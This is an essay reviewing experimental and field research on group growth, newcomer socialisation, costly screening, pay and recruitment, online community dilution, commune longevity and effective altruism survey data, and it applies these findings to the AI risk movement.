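The economist Roberto Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), tried to explain why large firms manage to coordinate when large groups in laboratories almost never do. Weber's students played a game in which each player privately chooses a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. A player's earnings depend on their own choice, *x*, and on the lowest choice anyone in the group made, *m*. In dollars, the payoff table amounts to

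payoff = 0.20 + 0.20*m* − 0.10*x*.

If three of four players choose 7 and the fourth chooses 4, the three earn $0.20 + $0.80 − $0.70, or 30 cents each, and the fourth earns 60 cents. If the fourth had also chosen 7, all four would have earned 90 cents each. But in the next round, anyone who expects someone to choose 4 again does best by choosing 4 too. Once everybody chooses 1, each player earns 30 cents, and anyone who tries 7 alone loses 30 cents, so the group tends to keep choosing 1.

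All the players in this game want everyone to choose 7, and nobody gains by exploiting the others. They fail only when they don't trust each other to choose 7, and that trust gets much harder as the group grows. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others is 90% likely to choose 7 and will otherwise choose 1. With one partner, choosing 7 earns 78 cents on average. With 11 partners, the chance that they all choose 7 is only 31%, and choosing 7 earns about 8 cents on average, less than the 30 cents the player is certain to get by choosing 1. In the fifth round of the earlier experiments that Weber collected, the lowest choice was 7 in 86% of the 37 pairs and 1 in all 14 groups of eight or more.

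Weber's idea was to start with two people and add the rest slowly. The experiment used 204 students at American universities, in 17 sessions of 12. Five groups had 12 players from the start. The other 12 groups grew from two players to 12, nearly always by one person at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these growing groups, newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. In the other three, newcomers waited in another room and did not know what had happened.

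| How the group reached 12 players | Sessions | Lowest choice in the fourth round with 12 players | Players choosing 7 in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% |
| Grew from 2, and newcomers saw earlier results | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% |
| Grew from 2, and newcomers saw nothing | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

Growing a group worked some of the time, and no experimenter had regularly got large groups to coordinate well in this game before. It failed completely when newcomers didn't know the group's history, even though those groups grew on the same schedule as five of the groups whose newcomers did know it, so slow growth alone was not enough. The evidence is weaker than 204 students might suggest, because players in one session influence each other. When Weber compared the groups that grew with a known history to those that started large, treating each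 session as a single observation, he found a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten.

Every growing group in these sessions grew slowly, so the evidence on speed comes from a companion experiment in which one participant acted as manager and decided how fast to add people. All four managers went too fast at first, and the lowest choice fell. Two of them started again more slowly and ended with 12-player groups whose lowest choices were 6 and 7. This fits Weber's mathematical model, in which slower growth does better as long as newcomers know the history. But four managers is a very small sample, and the two who succeeded had also had some practice.

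Some groups came to expect growth to do harm. In one of Weber's sessions, players seemed to adopt the rule that the lowest choice falls by one whenever somebody joins, and several lowered their own choices in advance. In one of the managed groups, all 12 players came to follow a rule that the lowest choice fell each time the group grew and rose by exactly one each time it didn't. Members of a movement who are convinced that growth will ruin it might similarly hold back effort or trust before any newcomer has done anything wrong.

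Weber's newcomers were just like the people they joined. In a later experiment, reported in *Maintaining Efficiency while Integrating Entrants from Lower Performing Groups*, Salmon and Weber (2017) created one group that coordinated well and another that coordinated badly, then let people move from the bad group to the good one. They tried five sets of rules: free movement, a limit of one entrant per round, an entry exam, and two combinations of the limit and the exam. Both the limit and the exam kept the good group coordinating well, though for different reasons. In principle, an entry rule might select better entrants, or it might reassure existing members, who would then have less reason to protect themselves by lowering their effort.

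Large groups can also form without anyone controlling entry. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave and merge groups in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Most of the communities ended up with large groups that coordinated well. Small founding groups set a norm of making maximum effort and not panicking when results dipped, and players who doubted it at first came to accept it. This is a kind of socialisation, though the players had a financial reason to accept the norm.

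How well these results apply to a movement depends on whether its work resembles the game, in which one careless person can ruin everyone's result. Non-violence and keeping secrets do resemble it. If one member of PauseAI attacked a data centre, thousands of peaceful members would suffer for it. Most of the AI risk movement's work is different, because a mediocre new researcher or a small donor doesn't cancel out the good ones. Weber's players also agreed from the start about what they wanted, so the experiment tests whether people trust each other to act on a shared aim. It can't show what happens when newcomers have other aims.

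### Costs that sort people

*Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) tested a theory Iannaccone had published two decades earlier, that sacrifices that look pointless keep free riders out of strict churches. The researchers put 120 students at George Mason University into groups of four and gave each student ten tokens. Each token a student kept was worth one experimental dollar (50 American cents). Each token given to the group paid 40 experimental cents to each of the four members, or 1.60 experimental dollars in total. If everyone gave all their tokens, each student earned 16 experimental dollars, and if nobody gave any, each earned 10. But any one student earned the most by keeping all ten tokens and sharing in what the others gave.

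In the main version, the students first chose how much to reduce the value of the tokens they kept, to between 55 and 95 cents each. The researchers grouped students who had made similar choices and applied the group's average reduction to all four members. Nobody received the lost money. If kept tokens are worth 60 cents, a student who keeps all ten loses four experimental dollars compared with the ordinary game, while a student who gives all ten away loses nothing. The less people contribute, the more they sacrifice, whereas a flat entrance fee or a long application form burdens generous and selfish people about equally.

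About four in ten students chose some sacrifice beyond the minimum. In the first round with this option, members of groups that made a sacrifice gave the group an average of 3.75 tokens if they had already played the ordinary game and 4.89 if they hadn't. Members of groups with the minimum reduction gave 1.34 and 2.50. The clearest evidence of sorting comes from the 60 students who played the ordinary game first. Twelve of them were classed as free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave, and none of these then chose a sacrifice. Another 25 were classed as "conditional cooperators", who give more when others give more, and 56% of them chose one.

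Sacrifice could also have raised contributions by changing the incentives, since a student gives up less by contributing a token when a kept token is worth less. To separate this effect from sorting, the researchers randomly assigned 40 more students to levels of sacrifice. At high levels, students who had chosen their groups gave 7.00 tokens in the first round and 7.25 in the second, while students placed there at random gave 4.06 and 4.38. Sorting therefore explains a good part of the effect. It is less clear whether the sacrifice has an effect by itself. Among the randomly assigned students, those with a high sacrifice gave slightly less than those with the minimum in the first round (4.06 against 4.50) and much more in the second (4.38 against 1.83).

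The averages for the students who chose a high sacrifice come from only 12 people in the first round and 20 in the second, so they could easily have been rather different. The screen also let in some free riders, who made up five of the 55 students in groups that made a sacrifice in the first round. Aimone and colleagues calculated that a free rider who entered a group with high sacrifice would have benefited about half the time. In their model, free riders are hard to keep out because they gain more when the committed members give more. A successful group therefore becomes more attractive to the people it was set up to exclude, much as Chapman thought happens with subcultures.

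*Playing with the Good Guys* (Brekke, Hauge and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in Oslo that tested a sacrifice that benefited others. The 87 students played in groups of three. Each had 60 Norwegian kroner (about $11) per round and could give any of it to the group. The experimenters doubled the gifts and split them equally among the members. Before playing, students chose between "blue" groups, where each member received an extra 50 kroner, and "red" groups, where each member's 50 kroner went to the Red Cross instead.

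Roughly 40% of the students chose red. Over ten rounds with fixed groups, members of red groups gave about 15 kroner more per round than members of blue groups. Over another 20 rounds, in which students chose again each time and played with new people, the difference was about 21 kroner. Gifts in blue groups fell over time, as they usually do in such experiments, but gifts in red groups did not. Joining a red group to exploit it never paid. A student who gave nothing would have earned an average of 87 kroner in blue groups and only 62 in red ones, because the generosity of the red members did not make up for the lost 50 kroner. The incentive against infiltration was therefore stronger than in the American experiment, where infiltrators would have roughly broken even.

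The students who chose red gave more on average from the outset, but the difference was too small to rule out chance until they had played together for a round or so. Brekke and colleagues had proposed a model in which this would happen. People try to come close to an amount they think they ought to give, and after each round they move that ideal towards what their group actually gave. If ĝ is a person's ideal, *ḡ* is the group's average gift and *λ* is the weight on the old ideal, then

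new ĝ = *λ*ĝ + (1 − *λ*)*ḡ*.

Suppose three people all start with an ideal of 40 kroner, but each gives four less than the ideal because giving is expensive. If *λ* is one-half, the ideal falls by two kroner a round, and by the tenth round it is 22. Three people who enjoy giving slightly more, enough to meet their ideal, would still be at 40. In this model, value drift depends on who joined. A survey taken on the first day would not have revealed this, because both groups started with the same ideal.

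The Oslo students chose whether to join red groups instead of being assigned at random, so joining one may also have made them behave better. Many were not very firm in their choice, with 65% switching at least once in the 20 rounds when they could and only 10% choosing red every time.

More recent work supports the idea of screening by cost, with some qualifications. In *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* (2022), researchers asked participants why they had chosen a group that required a costly signal or one that didn't. When the cost was high, an estimated 30% of people who played selfishly called the signal a waste of resources, against 14% of cooperators. When it was low, the figures were similar, at 12% and 16%. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018), in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, reviewed 62 papers on how groups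 form. They found that cooperative people are very sensitive to free riders however the group formed, and that letting people choose their own groups produced no more cooperation overall than having experimenters sort them. A careful admissions committee might therefore do as well as requiring a sacrifice, provided it can tell who is cooperative, but it usually has to guess because it can't watch people play as experimenters do.

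This is why Aimone and colleagues think sacrifice is especially useful where it is hard to monitor members and therefore hard to punish or exclude them. Much of the AI risk movement is in that position. An employer might ask for a sacrifice like the one in the Oslo experiment by paying a modest salary and giving charity the difference between that and what it would otherwise pay. But real applicants differ in how much money they have, while the students in both experiments all had the same amount to spend.

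### How large a determined minority must be

Newcomers may bring their own habits. Theorists' estimates of how much of a group it takes to overturn an established way of doing things had ranged from 10% to 40%. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

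The researchers then added people who secretly worked for them and always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where these people made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. At 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% switched. One pair of groups differed by a single added person, and the new name took over only in the group with the extra person.

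It would be a mistake to treat 25% as a limit on how fast a movement can grow, even though newcomers make up a quarter of a movement that grows by a third in a year. The researchers don't expect the number to be universal. In their model, it depends on how many past encounters people remember, and it rises somewhat if people are biased towards the old convention. Their players also had no reason to prefer one name to another, except that they wanted to match. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would not change their mind because a quarter of the people at a meeting disagree.

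The experiment is a better guide to customs, such as whether members attach probabilities to their claims or check a colleague's work before praising it. Even for customs, ordinary newcomers differ from the experiment's minority, who all wanted the same change and never gave way. Most people who join a movement want to fit in, and they arrive with a mixture of habits. A large number of recruits from a single company, party or church would be a closer match. In a growing movement, the most likely stubborn minority may be its veterans. If the effect also works in reverse, which the experiment did not test, a fairly small core of veterans who refuse to adapt could bring back a custom that the majority had dropped.

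### Pay, careers and who applies

In laboratory experiments, people choose between groups to earn a few dollars. Field experiments on hiring can show whether pay and prestige change who wants to do socially useful work. Three large field experiments gave different answers, partly because their researchers looked at different stages of recruitment and work. A better offer can change who applies without affecting who is hired, and even when it does affect hiring, the quality of the work may not suffer.

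In Mexico, higher pay attracted better applicants and did not put off public-spirited ones. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a government programme hiring development workers for some of the country's poorest municipalities. At each of 106 recruitment sites, the programme announced a monthly salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos, chosen at random. The higher salary drew applicants who did better on intelligence tests and had earned more in their previous jobs. They also scored at least as high on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. The programme made its job offers partly at random, so the researchers could show that the higher salary raised the acceptance rate by about 15 percentage points.

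The questionnaire is a weak point because it was part of the application and the desirable answers were not hard to guess. The researchers also had no data on how well people did the job. The experiment is therefore evidence that higher pay helps fill posts with able people, but it can't show that those people served the public better.

In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) found nearly the opposite in Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting village health promoters, who visit households and earn money by selling health products. The position was new in these villages, so people didn't know what it would pay. Deserranno varied whether the advertisement suggested low, medium or high earnings, while the actual terms stayed the same. Higher advertised earnings brought in more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill the vacancy. But people took the higher figure as a sign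 that the job did less for the community, and the most public-spirited were less likely to apply. This mattered because the most public-spirited promoters stayed longer and performed better.

On this account, money put off the people BRAC most wanted because of what they inferred from it about the job. If so, the effect should be weaker where applicants already know what a job is for. An experienced AI safety researcher learns little about the value of a well-known institute's work from a high salary there, but a student who has just heard of the field might well draw a conclusion from it, rightly or wrongly.

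*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) followed recruits in Zambia from the job advertisement to the health of their patients. The government was hiring its first community health assistants. In some of 48 districts, chosen at random, posters stressed the chance to serve the community, and in the rest they stressed the chance of promotion to more senior medical jobs. The salary and the real prospects were identical. All the recruits then trained together and heard the same facts about careers, so later differences between the two groups should come from who they were rather than what the job promised.

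The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average. But the difference was mainly among less talented applicants, most of whom were not hired. The people hired through the career posters had better qualifications than the other recruits and were about equally public-spirited. They visited 29% more households and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas where they worked, about 30% more women gave birth in health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was a quarter lower.

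The Zambian and Ugandan results conflict less than they seem to. In both countries, appealing to ambition or money drew applicants who were less public-spirited on average. Zambia had several applicants for each post, so its selection panels could pass over the weak ones. In Uganda some vacancies went unfilled even with a better offer, so BRAC had less room to choose. The offers also differed. A career ladder may appeal to able people who want to do more good in a bigger job, but a high earnings figure doesn't suggest a chance to do more good.

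A newer experiment separates the effect of pay on who joins from its effect on how hard they work. For *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (2021), Leaver, Ozier and colleagues advertised teaching jobs in Rwanda with either a fixed wage or performance pay. After the teachers started, the researchers unexpectedly reassigned the two kinds of contract at random among the schools. The teachers attracted by performance pay gave away less in a game that measured generosity, but they were no less effective in the classroom. By the second year, pupils of teachers hired and paid under performance contracts were about 0.2 standard deviations ahead, and most of the gain came from extra effort rather than from who had applied.

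| Country and offer | Who applied | Who took the job | How they performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico: higher salary | Abler people, no less public-spirited | A larger share accepted | No data |
| Uganda: higher advertised earnings | More people, but fewer of the most public-spirited | More vacancies filled, with fewer of the most public-spirited | The most public-spirited did better and stayed longer |
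| Zambia: career prospects | Less public-spirited on average | Abler and about equally public-spirited | Better |
| Rwanda: performance pay | About equally able | Less generous in a game | No worse, and better when on performance pay |

The experiments suggest that a better offer can lower the average commitment of applicants, as it did in two of the four countries, and that the consequences may depend on how well the organisation then chooses among them. They don't support a general rule that good pay fills an organisation with people who don't care.

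### Hiring when results are hard to measure

Suppose an organisation has 100 applicants, 60 of them committed to its aims. It raises salaries, and another 100 people apply, of whom 30 are committed. The committed share of applicants falls from 60% to 45%, but the number of committed applicants rises from 60 to 90. An employer who could identify the committed applicants perfectly would benefit from the larger pool. But suppose the employer relies on an interview that passes 80% of committed applicants and 40% of the rest. Before the salary rise, 75% of those who pass are committed, and afterwards 62% are. To get back to 75%, the interview would have to pass only about 22% of the uncommitted while still passing 80% of the committed. The numbers are invented, but they show why attracting more applicants can make it more important to judge them well.

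The Zambian panels were well placed to judge applicants because they could look at school results and included local people who might know them. Someone hiring for an AI policy group often chooses between strangers who have read the same blog posts. Experimenters can measure generosity by what people do with a small sum of money, but if employers used such a test, applicants would soon hear about it and give the money away whether or not they were generous.

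The results on performance are the hardest to apply to AI risk organisations. In Zambia and Rwanda, ambitious recruits had good reason to do the job well because other people could see the results. Supervisors could count household visits, and researchers could weigh children and test pupils. An organisation working to prevent an AI catastrophe can't observe whether it has prevented one. Its managers have to judge staff by papers, press coverage or colleagues' opinions, and someone who mainly wants a career will sensibly focus on those. Little is lost if that work is useful anyway. But if the most useful work is obscure or would embarrass a funder, commitment matters more than it did for the health workers, because nothing else would motivate anyone to do it. This argument is based on differences between the jobs, and none of these experiments tested it.

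All four studies also measured whether applicants cared about other people. For some purposes that is the wrong value to measure, because someone can care about other people without caring about the risks of AI.

Effective altruist groups have chosen between high and modest pay without an experiment of their own to guide them, but one would not be hard to run. A training programme with far more applicants than places could stress prestige in half its advertisements and the risk from AI in the other half, as the Zambian government did when it stressed careers in some advertisements and service in others. It could then admit people without knowing which advertisement they had seen. Comparing who applied would take a few weeks, but it would be more useful to compare the trainees years later, after some had received better-paid offers for other work.

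## Records of online communities and communes

Most laboratory groups last an afternoon, but online forums keep dated records of nearly everything their members have written, often for ten years or more. Researchers can therefore compare what thousands of people did before and after a rush of newcomers, and see who stopped posting. They can't tell from these records why someone stopped, since a regular may have disliked the newcomers or just had less time. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the growth, because forums usually grow for a reason, and that reason may also change the forum. If the members of a chess forum start discussing celebrity players, the discussion may become shallower and attract newcomers, who would then be a result of the change rather than its cause.

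### The September that never ended

The common belief that newcomers ruin online communities comes from Usenet, a collection of discussion groups older than the web. Each September, new university students got access to Usenet, broke the local customs and annoyed the regulars. In time the students either learned the customs or left, as Lin, Salehi and colleagues recount in *Better When It Was Smaller?* (2017). Then America Online, which sold internet access to ordinary households, connected its customers to Usenet (usually dated to September 1993, sometimes to 1994), and newcomers began arriving all year round. Regulars called this "Eternal September", and lecturers at Stanford University teach the term as "the permanent destruction of a community's norms due to an influx of newcomers".

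In this account, the timing of the arrivals mattered as well as their number. Usenet's regulars used to have most of a year to socialise each class of students before the next one came, but America Online's customers kept arriving all year. However, the evidence that Usenet was ruined is mostly complaints by regulars, who had already been complaining every September. The web also took off in the same years and would probably have changed Usenet regardless of who joined.

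### Forums that became popular overnight

Reddit offers a much better test. It consists of thousands of forums, each with its own subject and moderators, who can delete posts and ban people. For some years Reddit's administrators kept a list of "default" forums and automatically subscribed every new user to them. When they added a forum to the list, it grew enormously within weeks, and this growth had little to do with anything its members had just done.

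One of these forums was NoSleep, where people post horror stories and readers have to behave as if the stories were true. Even telling an author "nice story" breaks the rules. NoSleep had taken four years to reach 240,000 subscribers when Reddit made it a default forum in May 2014. The number of subscribers doubled in less than a month and was nearly eight million by October 2016.

For *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed 12 people from NoSleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories. The interviewees reported no great damage from its growth, and one said it had "gotten bigger but not necessarily worse". They gave much of the credit to the moderators, who were strict and used a private forum to agree on what to enforce. Ordinary members helped by voting down comments that treated the stories as fiction until Reddit's software hid them. Other software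 flagged likely violations, reminded people of the rules as they were about to comment, and limited each author to one story a day.

Some of these measures taught newcomers the rules, but many limited the harm that newcomers could do if they hadn't learned them. A group that can limit this harm has less need to socialise newcomers, and may work well even when a fairly small share of its members hold its values. Limiting harm is easier for a forum than for a movement, because NoSleep's moderators could remove a bad comment, but nobody can hide what a new member of a protest group has told a journalist.

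NoSleep, a horror forum, also changed its rules to preserve its character. After the influx, its moderators tightened the rule that stories must be believable and banned demons and vampires. Some established members resented this because they thought they could write about the supernatural believably. One writer contributed less as a result, and another member found the comments stilted. The interviews may have missed many more such people, since only one of the 12 interviewees described themselves as a former member.

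Lin and colleagues later analyzed more than 45 million comments from NoSleep and nine other forums that became defaults in 2013 or 2014. They compared the year before the change with a six-month transition and the year after that. The average comment score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by about 0.35 points during the transition, then rose to about 0.30 points above its old level. Complaints about stupid posts and the like became slightly rarer. Discussion topics remained as distinct from those on the rest of Reddit as before.

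The newcomers probably did cause the dip. The improvement afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score adds up votes, and a larger audience can raise it without liking the comments any better. Scores also rose and complaints fell a little on Facepalm, a forum that Reddit never made a default, although Facepalm had no dip.

Lin and colleagues also did not separate veterans from newcomers, so veterans may not have shared in the recovery. Suppose 80% of a forum's 100 regulars are happy with it. After 300 people join, only 60% of the regulars are happy, but 90% of the newcomers are. Overall satisfaction has risen to 82.5%, but the regulars who say the forum has got worse are right about their own experience. Some researchers therefore group users by the year they joined, as in *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016), which studied whether Reddit was getting "worse" over time.

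A simple model that Lin and colleagues proposed for the size of a forum may also explain why the dip was short. Let *A* be the number of active users in month *t*. If a share *p* of them leave each month and *c* new ones arrive, then

*A*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *p*)*A*ₜ + *c*,

and the forum settles at *c*/*p* users. Suppose that 20% leave each month and 2,000 arrive. The forum settles at 10,000 users, and a fifth of them are new in any month. If arrivals then jump to 10,000 a month, newcomers make up 56% of active users in the first month, 41% in the second and 34% in the third. Eventually the forum settles at 50,000, and once again a fifth of them are new. In this model a steady stream of newcomers, however large, swamps a forum only for a while, provided that they stay as long as earlier members did. For September to be eternal, the stream has to keep growing, or the newcomers have to leave before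 they have learned anything.

Large communities seem to be disrupted less than small ones by spikes in membership, according to research by Chan and colleagues cited in *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of a Reddit forum for people fed up with their jobs. Lin and colleagues similarly found that as a forum grew, its members concentrated their comments on a smaller proportion of the posts, and that this happened fastest while the forum was small. A movement could become more uniform in this way, with its members all discussing the same few essays, even if newcomers and veterans agreed about everything.

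All ten forums were large and popular before the change, and Reddit's administrators had picked them, perhaps partly because they were well run. A campaign group with a few hundred members is more like the small forums that Chan and colleagues found to be fragile.

Reddit as a whole mostly avoided the problem by adding forums. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) reports that the site grew massively from 2011 to 2020, while the average forum stayed between about 3,100 and 4,100 active users. Anyone could start a new forum for free. Reddit users interviewed for *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022) said that members of small forums can keep order by voting and telling each other off, while large forums need strict rules. Users who find those rules stifling often set up a related forum for jokes and chat. The AI risk movement has similarly split into groups with different demands and rules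 about protest, but unlike forums about beer and horror stories, its groups share a reputation and often a funder.

### Veterans who stop adapting

To explain why so many people feel that their community has deteriorated when so little has changed, Lin and colleagues suggested boredom or a sense of having less influence. An earlier study of language points to another possible explanation.

In *No country for old members* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues studied the complete records of two beer-review websites. Each site had run for more than ten years, and its several thousand contributors had developed their own vocabulary. On one site, for example, reviewers describing a beer's smell could write "aroma" or just "S". The researchers tracked which expressions were usual at each date and how closely each member's writing matched them, from first post to last.

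New members at first wrote differently from established members, then gradually learned the community's language. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a linguist's summary of the study, many of them then began inventing expressions and quickly picking up other people's. About a third of the way through their time on the site, they stopped adapting and kept using the expressions of their own generation while the community's usage changed. This proportion was about the same however long people stayed, so someone who was active for nine years would adapt for three and then find the site less and less familiar over the other six.

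On the beer sites, much of the innovation came from people who had learned the old ways before they began to change them, so a gap between newcomers and veterans is a less reliable sign of dilution. A movement could socialise every newcomer successfully and still drift away from its founders, because those newcomers would later make the changes.

Sharing a word for the smell of beer is different from sharing a value, and people can pick up a movement's vocabulary much faster than its priorities. The pattern could also mean either that people leave because the community has changed around them, or that they stop adapting because they are already losing interest.

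### When standards keep good people out

Strictness helped NoSleep through a surge, but it may have done lasting harm to Wikipedia. The English Wikipedia grew exponentially from 2004 to 2007. Its number of volunteer editors peaked in March 2007 and then fell steadily, as The New Republic reported in *Wikipedia is dying*. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration Community* (Halfaker et al., 2013) traced much of the fall to how existing editors responded to the boom. To protect article quality, they undid more of what newcomers wrote, often with algorithmic tools, and newcomers whose work was undone were less likely to continue. The site's formal rules also became harder to change, especially for newcomers.

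Some of the rejected work was vandalism, but editors also rejected more of what looked like honest attempts to help. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) notes that this rise in rejections was correlated with the decline. The correlation could have other explanations. For example, the most capable volunteers may have joined early, and the later ones may have been likely to leave anyway.

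A single website might also have been unlucky, so TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated most of the analysis on 769 wikis (websites that their readers can edit) hosted by the company Wikia, in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*. Their summary, *Is English Wikipedia's 'rise and decline' typical?* (2018), reports that the average wiki grew, levelled off and declined several years later. As wikis aged, editors undid more of the newcomers' work and fewer newcomers continued, and the two trends were related. Wikipedia's own newspaper, The Signpost (2020), pointed out that other communities peaked later than the English Wikipedia, so an outside cause such as the rise of Facebook fits the English Wikipedia's dates but may not fit theirs.

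Benjamin Mako Hill, who worked on both the NoSleep study and the study of 769 wikis, has continued to collect cases. The University of Washington (2025) reports that his team found similar life cycles in Wikipedias in various languages, fan sites, and sites for rock climbing and open-source software, with new content rising steeply and then beginning a gradual decline after five to seven years. According to the summary of a talk at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, Hill argues that newcomers kept arriving but the communities had become less open to them. He thinks this may be rational, which makes sense because newcomers can do more harm once there are good articles to spoil.

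Kiene and colleagues knew that their advice was in some tension with the research on Wikipedia. They suggested that the measures that save a community from chaos may also deter newcomers, and may be hard to undo once growth slows. NoSleep also had different needs from Wikipedia. It could run on a limited number of writers, and Reddit kept sending it readers however it treated them, whereas Wikipedia needed its newcomers to become editors. An AI safety training programme with far more applicants than places can be as strict as NoSleep, at least for now, but a local protest group that is short of volunteers needs its newcomers to become contributors, as Wikipedia did. LessWrong's moderators have to decide which of the two their forum resembles.

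Wikipedia's editors kept their stated standards but lost people, which is closer to hardening than to dilution. Growth can also change who holds power. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014) examines 683 Wikia wikis for signs of the "iron law", an old claim that every organisation ends up under the control of a few people, and concludes that it extends to volunteer projects like these. One of its hypotheses was that as a wiki grew, administrators would reject more work by experienced contributors as well as by newcomers. Veterans who favour tighter control over newcomers may find themselves subject to it too.

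### What communes demanded and how long they lasted

Records of communes are much sparser than those of forums, but they cover the whole life of groups whose members had a great deal at stake. A forum user can leave by closing a browser tab, but people who joined a commune often gave up their home, and sometimes their income, to live with others who shared an ideal.

Among 143 communes that operated in the United States between 1776 and 1900, 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years, against 17% of the secular ones (Stephan and Stephan, 1973). In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested whether costly demands could explain such differences. Their theory, which is close to Iannaccone's argument about strict churches, was that rituals and taboos help a group's members cooperate. They recorded what each of 83 19th-century communes required of its members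 and how long it lasted. The results only partly supported the theory. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but heavier demands made no clear difference among secular communes.

So a sacrifice may do little by itself. Perhaps it works only when members regard it as sacred, in which case a secular movement would gain little by copying it. But demanding communes may also have differed from lenient ones in unrecorded ways, such as having better leaders or more hostile neighbours. Longevity could even lead to more rules, since a commune that lasts 50 years has more time to add them than one that lasts two.

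Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) tried to account for such differences in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, a study of 454 modern American communes, 85 of which disbanded between 1995 and 2000. Religious communes again survived more often, at 86% against 78% of the others. But once the researchers controlled for other characteristics, only a commune's age, its size and whether it owned its land clearly mattered. Owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by about 2.5, and doubling the population raised them by about 39%. (Bader and colleagues describe a far larger effect of size, apparently because they misread a logarithm.) Neither religion nor a joining fee had a statistically significant effect.

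Fees and religion may still matter. In the full analysis, which covers only the 233 communes with complete data, a joining fee roughly doubled the odds of survival, and religion raised them by about half. These are large effects, but the sample was too small to distinguish them from luck, especially as most of the communes survived. The researchers also left out 96 communes that they could not trace, many of which had probably folded. If all of them had, the share that disbanded would be 33% rather than 19%.

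Dunbar and Sosis (2018) report in *Optimising human community sizes* that communities of about 50, 150 and 500 people are unusually common and last longer than others, and that a religious ideology seems to help the larger ones hold together. They admit they can't explain why those sizes work so well. Without an explanation, the numbers are a weak basis for deciding how large a local group should be.

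A commune can survive without keeping its values. Most communes that last go through large changes, as Bader and colleagues note, so the longest-lived may include some that their founders would have disowned. Others collapsed while their members still believed in their values. When Bader and colleagues asked former members what had gone wrong, one group blamed its leadership and the lack of any way to settle conflicts, another had lost key people to family obligations, and a third had folded after someone sold the land. In a study of communes by the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, the best single predictor of whether a member would leave was how few of the other members said they loved that person.

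## Surveys and membership figures from effective altruism

Effective altruists have answered direct questions about their own views, which tells us more about the movement than comparisons with beer websites and communes can. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, runs the EA Survey. It has come out in most years since 2014 and had 2,078 respondents in 2024. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) counts the people who use its events, courses and websites. The main weakness of both sets of figures is that they seldom include people who have left the movement.

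### Whether newcomers want different things

The 2024 survey gives little sign that recent joiners have different priorities from veterans, as we would expect if growth had diluted the movement. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan, 2026) reports that about 1,850 people rated how much priority various causes should get and said how they would divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. Julie Pedersen and David Moss analysed whether the answers depended on people's age, gender, ethnicity, year of joining, whether they were students, and how engaged they felt with effective altruism. Engagement was the strongest predictor of priorities, and the only one that made a substantial difference to how people divided the resources. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% to causes that concern the long-term future, including global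 catastrophes, and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively.

However, this analysis could hide a real difference between newcomers and veterans, because it compares people who are equally engaged, and newcomers have had less time to become engaged. Suppose, as an invented example, that highly engaged people rate AI risk at 4.2 out of 5 on average and everyone else rates it at 3.6. If 70% of veterans but only 40% of newcomers are highly engaged, veterans average 4.02 and newcomers 3.84. An analysis that controlled for engagement would show no difference between the two groups. Anyone worried about dilution also needs the unadjusted averages, because they include the effect of newcomers being less engaged.

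It is also unclear why engagement matters. People may come to care more about AI through socialisation, as they spend time with other effective altruists. Or people who already care about AI may feel at home and get involved, while people who care most about climate change lose interest. Moss and Schmiess found in an earlier survey that support for long-term causes rose with engagement, so the pattern has lasted. But a survey that questions each person only once can't show why engagement and support for these causes are linked.

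Respondents also rated their agreement with eight statements that Rethink Priorities had first used in 2022. The averages hardly changed, and even the notable shifts were about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of the statements tests CEA's principles directly. Two are about whether ants have experiences such as pain, and another is about the value of digital minds. A direct test would be hard to write, because almost nobody in the movement would deny being impartial or wanting to know the truth.

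Averages can also stay the same while the respondents change. Around 1,900 people gave their gender in the 2024 survey, down about 40% from more than 3,200 in 2022. Perhaps the missing people thought much like those who stayed, or perhaps the movement lost similar numbers from opposite camps. For example, respondents were neutral on average about whether the very long-term future matters most, but only because many agreed and many disagreed.

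In 2015 respondents clearly ranked global health and poverty first, but 35% called AI risk a top priority in 2024, and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Some of this change may only reflect who answered each year, though an influx of young recruits does not seem to explain the most recent part of it. Respondents' average age rose from 29.7 in 2020 to 32.4 in 2024, and the share who were undergraduates fell from 17.7% to 9.4%.

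### Satisfaction and plans to stay

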